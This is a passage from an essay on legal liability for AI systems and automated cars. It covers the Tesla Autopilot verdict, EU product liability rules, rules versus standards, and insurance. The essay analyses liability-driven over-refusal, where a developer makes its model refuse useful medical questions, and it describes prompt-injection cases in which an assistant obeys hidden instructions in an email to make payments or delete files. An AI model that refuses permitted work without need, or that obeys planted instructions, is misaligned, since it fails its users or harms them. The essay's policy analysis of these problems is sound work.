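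The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew of the danger, how badly it had behaved and what it could afford, but not to set an amount that would ruin it. Punitive damages made up 82% of what Tesla was ordered to pay, so the case is poor evidence that percentage shares are enough to deter a manufacturer. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, which was more than its share of the compensation but only about a quarter of the total.

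The percentages also affect the punitive damages, because Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation awarded. If compensation means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award is below it, but if it means only Tesla's share, the cap is $127.71 million. Tesla prefers the second reading and points out that under the first, a defendant 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss could owe $3,000 in compensation and $900,000 in punitive damages. One could answer that a small share of the blame for an accident doesn't mean the defendant's own conduct was mild.

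In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. The appeal is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

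The Chamber warns in its brief that verdicts like this one turn manufacturers into insurers of every injury connected with a new product. It also argues that adding the missing features can create new dangers. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind. That is a reasonable argument that the design was not defective. The complaint about insuring every injury is weaker, at least for compensation, since Tesla has to pay only a third of it. It applies better to the punitive damages.

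The result would have been very different if the same car, driven the same way, had hurt McGee instead. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. In those states, the cut-off gives the developer a complete misuse defence whenever the user is the victim and bears most of the blame. California has no cut-off, so a jury in *Raine* that blamed Adam for more than half of the harm would reduce his family's damages but not eliminate them.

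### The EU's rule on third parties

The European Union's Product Liability Directive protects the victim from most of this. Under Article 13, once the victim has proved a defect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability (European Union, 2024).

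Courts treat the victim's own fault differently, and may reduce the damages for it or refuse them altogether. The woman whose email assistant deleted her family photographs on a stranger's orders could lose some of her compensation if she had carelessly ignored an update that would have stopped the attack.

If a crash like McGee's happened in the EU, involving a car sold after the directive takes effect, and a court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders their full compensation. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of that money from the driver under national law. The percentages would matter only between the manufacturer and the driver, and the manufacturer would bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay.

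The directive makes businesses jointly and severally liable as well. If the developer of an assistant built it on another firm's defective model, the victim could claim the whole loss from either. The firm that paid could then seek to recover money from the other, unless the other is a small software supplier and the manufacturer using its component has agreed to waive that right. This exception protects small suppliers to large manufacturers. In many AI products, however, a small firm builds on a large laboratory's model, and the small firm may have to pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from the laboratory.

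The directive does not guarantee payment if everyone liable is insolvent. It allows member states to use or set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money.

### How large a share has to be

Economists write expected harm as p(x, y)H, where H is the size of the loss and p is its probability, which depends on the developer's care (x) and the user's care (y).

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker could use a flaw in an AI assistant to steal $100 million from its customers. The developer can cut that chance to 1% by adding a safeguard that costs $0.6 million. This reduces expected harm from $2 million to $1 million, so the safeguard is worth its price to society.

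Whether the developer buys the safeguard depends on the liability rule. If the developer always pays a fixed share s of the loss, the safeguard saves it s × $1 million, which exceeds the safeguard's $0.6 million cost only if s is above 60%. If the developer pays its share only when it has omitted the safeguard, adding the safeguard cuts its expected payment from s × $2 million to zero, so any share above 30% is enough.

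| Developer's share | Saving if it always pays its share | Saving if it pays only after omitting the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 33% | $0.33 million | $0.66 million |
| 70% | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $2 million |

If the developer's share of the fault were 33%, the share the jury gave Tesla, it would buy the safeguard under the second rule but not the first. If its share were 20%, it wouldn't buy the safeguard under either rule. If the other 80% belongs to a thief who can't pay, a court can correct this by making the developer liable for the whole loss when it omitted the safeguard, so that spending $0.6 million saves the developer $2 million.

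A sharp line at reasonable care can therefore coexist with graded shares, because the line determines whether the developer pays and the share determines how much. A developer that falls below reasonable care goes from paying nothing to paying a share of the entire loss, and this jump provides most of the developer's incentive to take care. The developer would make the same decision whether a jury assigned it 40% of the fault or 60%.

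Fixed shares also may not motivate both parties at once. Suppose the customers can check large payments by hand for $0.2 million in total, which lowers the risk by half a percentage point whether or not the developer has added its safeguards. That cuts the expected loss by $0.5 million, so the customers will do it only if they bear more than 40% of the loss. The developer will add its safeguards only if it bears more than 60%, so no split of the loss will get both to act.

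Drawing the line at reasonable care gives both the developer and its customers a reason to take precautions. A developer with the safeguard pays nothing, so the customers bear all the remaining loss and have good reason to check. If the customers check and the developer omits the safeguard, the developer is the only careless party that can pay. It then expects to pay $1.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

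This depends on courts knowing which precautions are worth taking and on victims being able to prove that the developer omitted them. If victims can prove it only half the time, the share needed to make the safeguard worthwhile rises from 30% to 60%. Full liability would still work, since it needs proof in only three cases out of ten. But full liability also increases the effect of a court's mistakes. A safeguard that costs $1.5 million and prevents $1 million of harm isn't worth buying, but a developer that expected a court to demand it would buy it to avoid paying $2 million. With a 50% share, the developer would save only $1 million by buying the safeguard, so it wouldn't buy it.

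### When the loss exceeds what the developer owns

These calculations assume that the developer can pay. As Ramakrishnan argues, a firm facing ruin has little reason under strict liability to make a catastrophe smaller.

In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster. It can choose among three safety regimes. The last column multiplies the risk of disaster by the $5 billion the developer could lose.

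| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. Under strict liability, however, the basic regime is best for the developer, because it costs $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would spend $50 million and owe no damages, so a negligence rule would lead the developer to a better choice than strict liability would.

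Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. On these figures, that seems right only for the advanced one. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and the developer never expects to lose more than $100 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt that regime under any liability rule. If it expected courts to require the comprehensive regime, it would choose the basic one and accept the risk of liability. Executives may value the company's survival more than these figures reflect, since their careers depend on it.

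Companies may also listen to their lawyers. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, counsel can't make that argument, and decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who are less sensitive to the risk.

Dividing fault by percentage gives a developer more reason to limit damage only in medium-sized disasters. A developer with $5 billion and a 20% share of fault can pay its part of any loss up to $25 billion, so it saves money by limiting damage up to that amount. Under full liability, a $5 billion loss would already take everything it has, and it would gain nothing from limiting damage above that. But the 20% share never makes the developer pay more than full liability would, and it saves the developer only 20 cents for each dollar of harm prevented.

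### Shares in the invoice case

Suppose a jury again assigns 50% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the attacker, 30% to the company and 20% to the developer. Suppose also that the company has managed to overcome the economic-loss rule and its contract with the developer. States have different rules for who bears the missing attacker's half.

| Rule for the attacker's share | Developer pays | Company bears |
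|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The developer and the company divide it in proportion to their fault | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| The developer covers it | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| The jury ignores the attacker, and the state has a cut-off at half | $0 | $100,000 |

There is a good argument for making the developer cover the wrongdoer's share. Under section 14 of the Restatement on apportioning liability, a defendant that failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. Theft through a stranger's email would be such a risk for the developer. A California court might reach the same result on a different ground, because joint and several liability still applies there to financial losses such as stolen money.

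The last row, which leaves the criminal out, gives an odder result. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown gunman shot a man in a Walmart car park, and Florida's highest court held that the businesses responsible for security could not reduce their liability by sharing the blame with the gunman. The court reasoned that a careless defendant shouldn't benefit from a crime that its carelessness foreseeably allowed. Florida changed this rule for property owners in 2023. Leaving the criminal out helps a blameless victim but can hurt one who was partly at fault, because the remaining percentages have to add up to 100. The company's 30% and the developer's 20% become 60% and 40%, so in a state with a cut-off the company gets nothing.

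If the money belonged to a client that had done nothing wrong, the client would recover $50,000 under several liability and the full $100,000 under joint and several liability. The client would probably sue the company, which it knows, and leave the company to pursue the developer.

### When percentages blur accountability

In *Benavides*, the percentages did not hide what Tesla had done. The jury had to decide whether Tesla was at fault before assigning it a share, and did so after a public trial. Cummings said that until then the driver had been Tesla's "scapegoat". If the law had forced the jury to choose between misuse and malfunction, the driver's 67% share suggests that it might have chosen misuse, in which case Tesla would have paid nothing.

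The danger is greater when most of the blame goes to a criminal who has disappeared. A jury might well assign 90% to the attacker in the invoice case, 6% to the company and 4% to the developer. Under several liability the developer would then owe $4,000 instead of $20,000, though its assistant was no safer. The developer would benefit from describing the attacker as cunning and wicked, and the attacker wouldn't be in court to disagree, which brings back most of the misuse defence. If the developer has to cover the attacker's share, it gains nothing from this argument, and the dispute is between the developer and the company, either of which could have prevented the loss.

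Joint and several liability can also make accountability less clear, because victims tend to sue whoever has money. A client might ignore the company that removed its payment checks and claim everything from a large developer that was 1% at fault. The developer could recover the company's share later, but only if the company was still solvent. A defendant's wealth is a poor guide to how easily it could have prevented the harm, and a developer that expects to pay for the harm caused by every careless customer may refuse to sell to small firms.

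How well the shares track responsibility will also depend on who controls the system. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, observe that autonomous AI tends to shift control from users to producers, which may justify shifting responsibility as well. McGee was at the wheel with his foot on the accelerator. If the car had no driver, a jury would have to assign his 67% to someone else, most obviously the manufacturer. The company in the invoice case had also given up control of its payments, but by choice, and it could have taken that control back by asking a clerk to approve them.

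## What graded rules cost regulators, firms and insurers

Working out who was to blame for the theft of $100,000 could easily cost more than $100,000 once the developer, the company and the court have paid for experts and lawyers. A cruder law might divide the loss less fairly but still leave everybody better off.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

The best-known analysis of this trade-off is by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule is a law whose content lawmakers settle in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard gets its content only when somebody applies it to what has already happened, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. Standards usually cost more to use, because firms have to guess what a court will decide and the court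 then has to decide it. (The EU's "technical standards" for AI are closer to rules in this sense.)

Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, so a graded law can be either. A schedule of fines that rises with every dollar of loss is a graded rule, while the percentages of fault a jury assigns are a graded standard. People who complain that grading is unpredictable usually have something like the jury's percentages in mind.

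Suppose a rule on AI payment fraud costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per case to apply, while a graded standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the graded standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.2 million | $3 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $101 million |

Rules therefore suit common events, and standards suit rare ones. Hidden instructions in invoices may soon be common enough to justify a rule. Escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack are probably too rare, and the next one may look quite different.

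Wrong decisions add to the cost of both laws. A rule ignores circumstances that a court would consider under a standard, so suppose the rule gets 15% of cases wrong and the standard 5%, and each mistake costs society $500,000. Mistakes then add an average of $75,000 per case under the rule and $25,000 under the standard, and the two laws cost the same at 225 cases instead of 100.

The cost of legal advice favours the rule, because firms pay for advice even if they never go to court. If advice costs a firm $2,000 under the rule and $10,000 under the standard, and the law covers 500 firms, the standard costs them an extra $4 million and the break-even point falls to 125 cases. With 2,000 firms the extra cost is $16 million, and the standard is more expensive even if nobody sues. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Even a very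 fair standard won't improve the behaviour of a small company that can't afford to ask a lawyer about it.

These figures don't account for how fast AI changes. If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule after two years, the $10 million they spent on it lowers the cost of decisions for only those two years. Courts can adapt a standard as AI changes, and applying it gets cheaper as they publish rulings that other firms can follow. But settlements produce no rulings, and a jury that assigns a car maker 33% of the fault doesn't explain how it reached that figure, so other car makers learn little from the verdict.

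The two-way split is a very cheap rule to apply in cases like the scam letters and the invented dose, where hardly anybody would dispute the label. In a mixed case, though, a judge must first decide what "misuse" and "malfunction" mean, so the parties bear the legal costs of a standard. Mistakes are also hard to see under the split. If a court calls the invoice case misuse and finds the developer not liable, nobody records an error, even if the developer could have done a lot to prevent the loss.

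### Kolber's argument against sharp thresholds

A threshold can also treat two nearly identical cases very differently. The law professor Adam Kolber developed this objection in "Smooth and Bumpy Laws" (2014) and applied it to sentencing in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). He calls a law smooth if the consequence changes gradually with the conduct, and bumpy if a tiny change in conduct can have a huge effect. Kolber accepts that the law has to draw lines, but thinks that crossing one needn't matter so much. For example, somebody who has barely committed a crime could get a very light punishment.

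Suppose a regulator runs the same test on every AI assistant and fines the developer $1 million if the assistant obeys hidden instructions more than 1% of the time. A developer whose assistant fails 0.99% of the tests pays nothing, and one whose assistant fails 1.01% pays $1 million. A smooth fine of $1 million per percentage point would cost them $990,000 and $1,010,000. (The regulator should use its own test, because measuring developers against their own safety targets would bring back Geistfeld's perfection tax.)

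The usual reply is that thresholds are cheaper to run and easier to predict. Eisenberg observes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that the law values predictability as well as proportion between wrongdoing and punishment. With a threshold, the regulator can give most assistants a quick, crude test, because it makes no difference whether a bad one fails 5% or 6% of the time. With the smooth fine, every fraction of a percentage point changes how much someone pays.

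If a retest could shift a score by 0.1 points, all 100 developers in a market could gain up to $100,000 under a smooth fine by asking for one. With a threshold, perhaps five would be close enough to it to ask for a retest, but each would have $1 million at stake. Smoothing tends to produce more disputes over smaller sums, and whether that is an improvement depends on what a dispute costs. If fees were $150,000, all five developers near the threshold would contest their fines, while nobody would contest the smooth fine.

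Thresholds can also usefully influence behaviour, since under negligence law the jump in liability at reasonable care gives a developer most of its reason to take care. But a developer whose assistant fails 0.5% of the tests has no reason under the threshold to get to 0.4%, while the smooth fine would fall by $100,000. Kolber's objection is stronger when the jump means years in prison than when it means a fine for a company.

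In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), Kolber also complains that scholars argue about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification, so it is hard to tell whether they really disagree. The complaint fits the debate about AI closely. Whether a jailbreak is misuse or malfunction matters little if the answer only decides which chapter of a report covers it, but if the answer decides who pays, the split is about as bumpy as a law can be. In the invoice case, one word would move the developer's bill from $100,000 to nothing. The split does avoid the cost of measuring anything, but it gives both parties good reason to spend heavily on arguing about the word.

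### The precedent of self-driving cars

British lawmakers have already had to choose between a graded scale and a single cutoff for self-driving cars. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale published by SAE International, a professional association. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 it can stop safely if nobody responds, and at Level 5 it can drive itself anywhere a person could.

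In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, two official law-reform bodies, recommended a single legal threshold instead. A vehicle would count as self-driving if it could drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road, the vehicle or its driving. The Commissions accepted that automation is technically a continuum, and that a very good driver-assistance system may look much like a self-driving one.

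The Commissions' main reason was that people "either pay attention or they do not". Research shows that people are worse at passively watching a task than at doing it, and once their minds have wandered they can't respond quickly to an imminent crash. It would therefore be unfair to tell someone in the driving seat that they may look away and then blame them for what they failed to see. Most respondents to the Commissions' consultation agreed that a system that needs monitoring shouldn't be called self-driving. A clear line would also give manufacturers a target.

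The SAE levels would have made a poor legal test. They express what the designer intended, and SAE says that no complete set of tests can verify a system's level. The Commissions found that even people in the industry disagreed about what each level covered. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether the car can reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, but stopping in its lane can count, and some Level 3 systems can also do that.

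| | Driver assistance | Self-driving, with a person in the driving seat |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system |
| Who answers for speeding or running a red light | The driver, who can be prosecuted | The firm that put the vehicle forward for authorisation, through the safety regulator |
| Who answers for insurance, loading and children's seat belts | The driver | The person in the driving seat |
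| What an injured victim must show | Usually that the driver was careless | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, after which the insurer pays |

The Commissions also rejected several exceptions that would have left some responsibility with the user. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 system to react to a burst tyre. German law requires the user to notice "obvious circumstances", and French law requires the user to give way to emergency vehicles. The Commissions replied that drivers often handle burst tyres badly even when paying attention, and that a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. They worried that manufacturers could use such exceptions to blame people for system failures. An AI developer could similarly blame a user for a system failure by calling it misuse.

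Even with the line, somebody still has to make graded judgments about how safe is safe enough and how long a user needs to take over after a warning. A UN regulation on lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of ten seconds, but the Commissions found too little evidence to recommend a fixed period. They wanted a government minister to set the general safety standard, and left the takeover time to the authority that authorises each vehicle. In Kaplow's terms, that moves much of the cost of these decisions to before the crash, when specialists can make them once for thousands of cars instead of a court making them after every accident.

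It has also taken a long time. Parliament adopted the approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but most of the system still depends on further regulations. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 firms may not advertise a car in the UK as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has recognised it as such (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the safety principles for approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). They will require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

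By June, the government had listed no vehicles as self-driving under an earlier law of 2018 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). London's first robotaxi service started without using the new permits. Its cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human on board (Popa, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising correspondence with a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework, nearly six years after the Commissions reported.

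The threshold would not have settled a case like *Benavides*. Autopilot required George McGee to watch the road, so in Britain he would have remained the driver, and a court might still have had to divide the blame between him and Tesla. His lack of money would have mattered less to the victims, though, because British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people.

Responsibility is harder to divide between user and developer for an AI office assistant than for a self-driving car. A car may need either a driver's full attention or none, but a company can approve payments above $5,000 and let the assistant make the rest. Lawmakers could still draw a line for each function separately. If a developer sold an assistant as able to pay bills unattended, the developer would answer for wrong payments the assistant made alone, and the company would answer for those a clerk approved.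 Whether an attacker had caused the wrong payment would matter mainly to the police. The Commissions took a similar approach to outsiders when they recommended separate criminal offences for people who interfere with self-driving vehicles.

Unlike the two-way split, this kind of line depends on who had control before a loss, which the parties can know in advance. They learn whether a loss was misuse or malfunction only afterwards, if at all.

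### What insurers cover and what they now exclude

Insurers care about intention too, but mainly the policyholder's. Under Section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer isn't liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act, but the policyholder's negligence doesn't release the insurer. A company that deliberately used its assistant to defraud suppliers could not claim the loss from its insurer, though a developer whose careless design let a thief in might be able to, since the thief is somebody else. In a mixed case, an insurer therefore learns very little from the word "misuse" without knowing whose misuse it was.

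The invoice case might also go uncovered because of how policies are worded. Commercial general liability policies, which most US businesses buy, pay mainly for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. A company that has lost money would more likely claim on its crime or cyber policy. Many of those policies are written for cases where a fraudster deceives an employee or a hacker breaks into a computer, and an insurer could argue that neither happened when an AI assistant obeyed an email.

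Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they may have covered it by default. The industry calls this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. One worry is that AI can repeat a mistake very quickly. A badly calibrated camera system on a production line could pass a whole batch of faulty goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one.

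In January 2026 the company that drafts standard US policy wording, Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

| Form | Cover it removes for losses arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
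| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover |

By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. By the middle of the year, state filings contained 2,369 records of such exclusions, which is not the number of customers who have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) adds in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available to replace the excluded cover.

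These exclusions ignore the distinction between misuse and malfunction. Suppose a ladder maker has a chatbot write its safety manual, the manual gives the wrong maximum load, and a customer falls. The exclusion could apply whether the chatbot invented the figure or an angry employee told it to. The parties would instead argue over the words "arising out of". It is unclear whether they cover a manual that an engineer checked, or one that the chatbot only translated. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over how far the exclusions reach. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest because brokers make money by placing cover, but policyholders also have reason to worry about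 this uncertainty.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, defends them by arguing that some insurers might otherwise refuse a customer altogether. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler also interviewed, thinks other insurers may prefer to charge extra to cover AI, because customers who use it everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it.

An extra premium works like a graded rule. Suppose an assistant that pays bills without human approval has an 8% chance each year of losing $100,000, and a clerk's approval reduces that to 1%. An insurer that knew this would charge about $7,000 a year more to cover the assistant without a clerk, before adding its own costs. The company would then have a clerk approve payments if the checks cost less than that. An exclusion can't give the company a premium to compare with the cost of checking, although a company with no cover also has a strong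 reason to check.

Shared fault is not necessarily harder to insure than an all-or-nothing rule. A developer with a 20% chance of owing $1 million has the same expected loss as one that always owes $200,000, and a small firm could more easily survive the second. Insurers can average such losses over many customers. They have more trouble when a single flaw affects all the customers at once, however the incidents are labelled.

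### Insurers as regulators of frontier AI

Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay for their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging riskier customers more, inspecting them and refusing those that don't take precautions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

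He finds that insurers can add the most where developers have too little reason to be careful. A developer may be unable to pay for a disaster, be racing its competitors, or have overconfident founders. Insurers can add less for ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish a bad product by leaving. The invoice case is mostly an accident of this kind. Developers' incentives fall furthest short for catastrophes that hit people who were never customers.

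In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster. No liability rule gave that developer a financial reason to choose the comprehensive safety regime, but an insurer might. Suppose the law required the developer to buy $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected payout.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Risk of disaster | Premium | Total |
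|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $500 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $250 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $50 million | $250 million |

The comprehensive regime is now the cheapest for the developer as well as the best for everyone else, but only if the insurer can tell the regimes apart. Otherwise it will charge every developer the same premium, and the developer will save money by having no safety regime at all. Nobody has decades of data on AI disasters to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk, so premiums would rest heavily on judgement.

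Trout cites critics of regulation by insurance, who found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. He thinks a broad insurance requirement would probably repeat these failures. He proposes a narrow one that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned jointly by the developers, so that each has a reason to watch the others. He doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer without a law, and he would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

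Trout also finds that insurance regulates best when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault, because the insurer then doesn't have to predict how a court would divide the blame between a developer and a criminal. Compulsory insurance would weaken Ramakrishnan's objection about bankruptcy, but only up to the policy limit, which is a quarter of the damage in this example.

### Refusing too much and investigating too little

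Developers can also protect themselves by making their models less useful. Suppose a developer earns 5 cents for answering a certain type of medical question, and each answer is worth $2 to the user. One answer in 100,000 leads to $100,000 of harm, an average of $1 per answer, so society gains from the answers overall. But if the developer thinks there is a 10% chance it will have to pay for any harm, each answer costs it 10 cents on average, and it does better to refuse. It would start answering if that chance fell below 5%.

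A vague standard makes this worse, because even a careful developer can't be sure that a court will agree it was careful. Courts also hear from only one side, because the family of someone harmed by an answer may sue, while a patient who got no answer usually has no claim and may never know how the refusal harmed them. As Ramakrishnan argues, a court hearing a negligence claim can weigh the benefits that the developer can't charge for, but that changes how a model behaves only if the developer can predict the court's view. A rule that listed the checks a model must make before discussing doses might do more good than a subtler standard.

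Under a complete misuse defence, the developer would owe nothing when a user abused an answer, so it would face much less pressure to refuse requests. The harm would still average $1 an answer, but victims would bear it instead of the developer. The developer would then have less reason to build a filter that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out what its models do. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an assistant has a flaw that would cost customers $10 million. Looking for the flaw would cost $200,000, and fixing it would cost another $1 million. Looking, and fixing the flaw if it exists, would therefore cost $400,000 on average and prevent $2 million of expected harm. But if customers could prove carelessness only one time in ten against a developer that never looked, that developer would expect to pay them $200,000,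 so it would save money by not looking.

The investigation can hurt the developer if it finds a flaw that the developer then leaves unfixed, since the report would prove that later harm was foreseeable. Companies often have their lawyers commission such reports in the hope of keeping them confidential, but this doesn't always work. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the people suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

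The two-way split also gives a firm that must report malfunctions but not misuse a reason to stop investigating as soon as it finds an outsider to blame. In the invoice case, the firm would find one in about five minutes, and nobody would go on to ask why the assistant had obeyed.

Other industries have dealt with this by separating reporting from punishment. US pilots who accidentally break a rule and tell NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to treat bad driving by a self-driving car mainly as something to learn from, but they also wanted firms to have a duty of candour. They recommended making it a crime for firms to hide or misrepresent safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers could also be liable. The Automated Vehicles Act includes such offences. Under a similar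 law, an AI developer would risk less by reporting a flaw than by hiding it. It could still avoid both risks by never looking for flaws, unless the law also required it to look.
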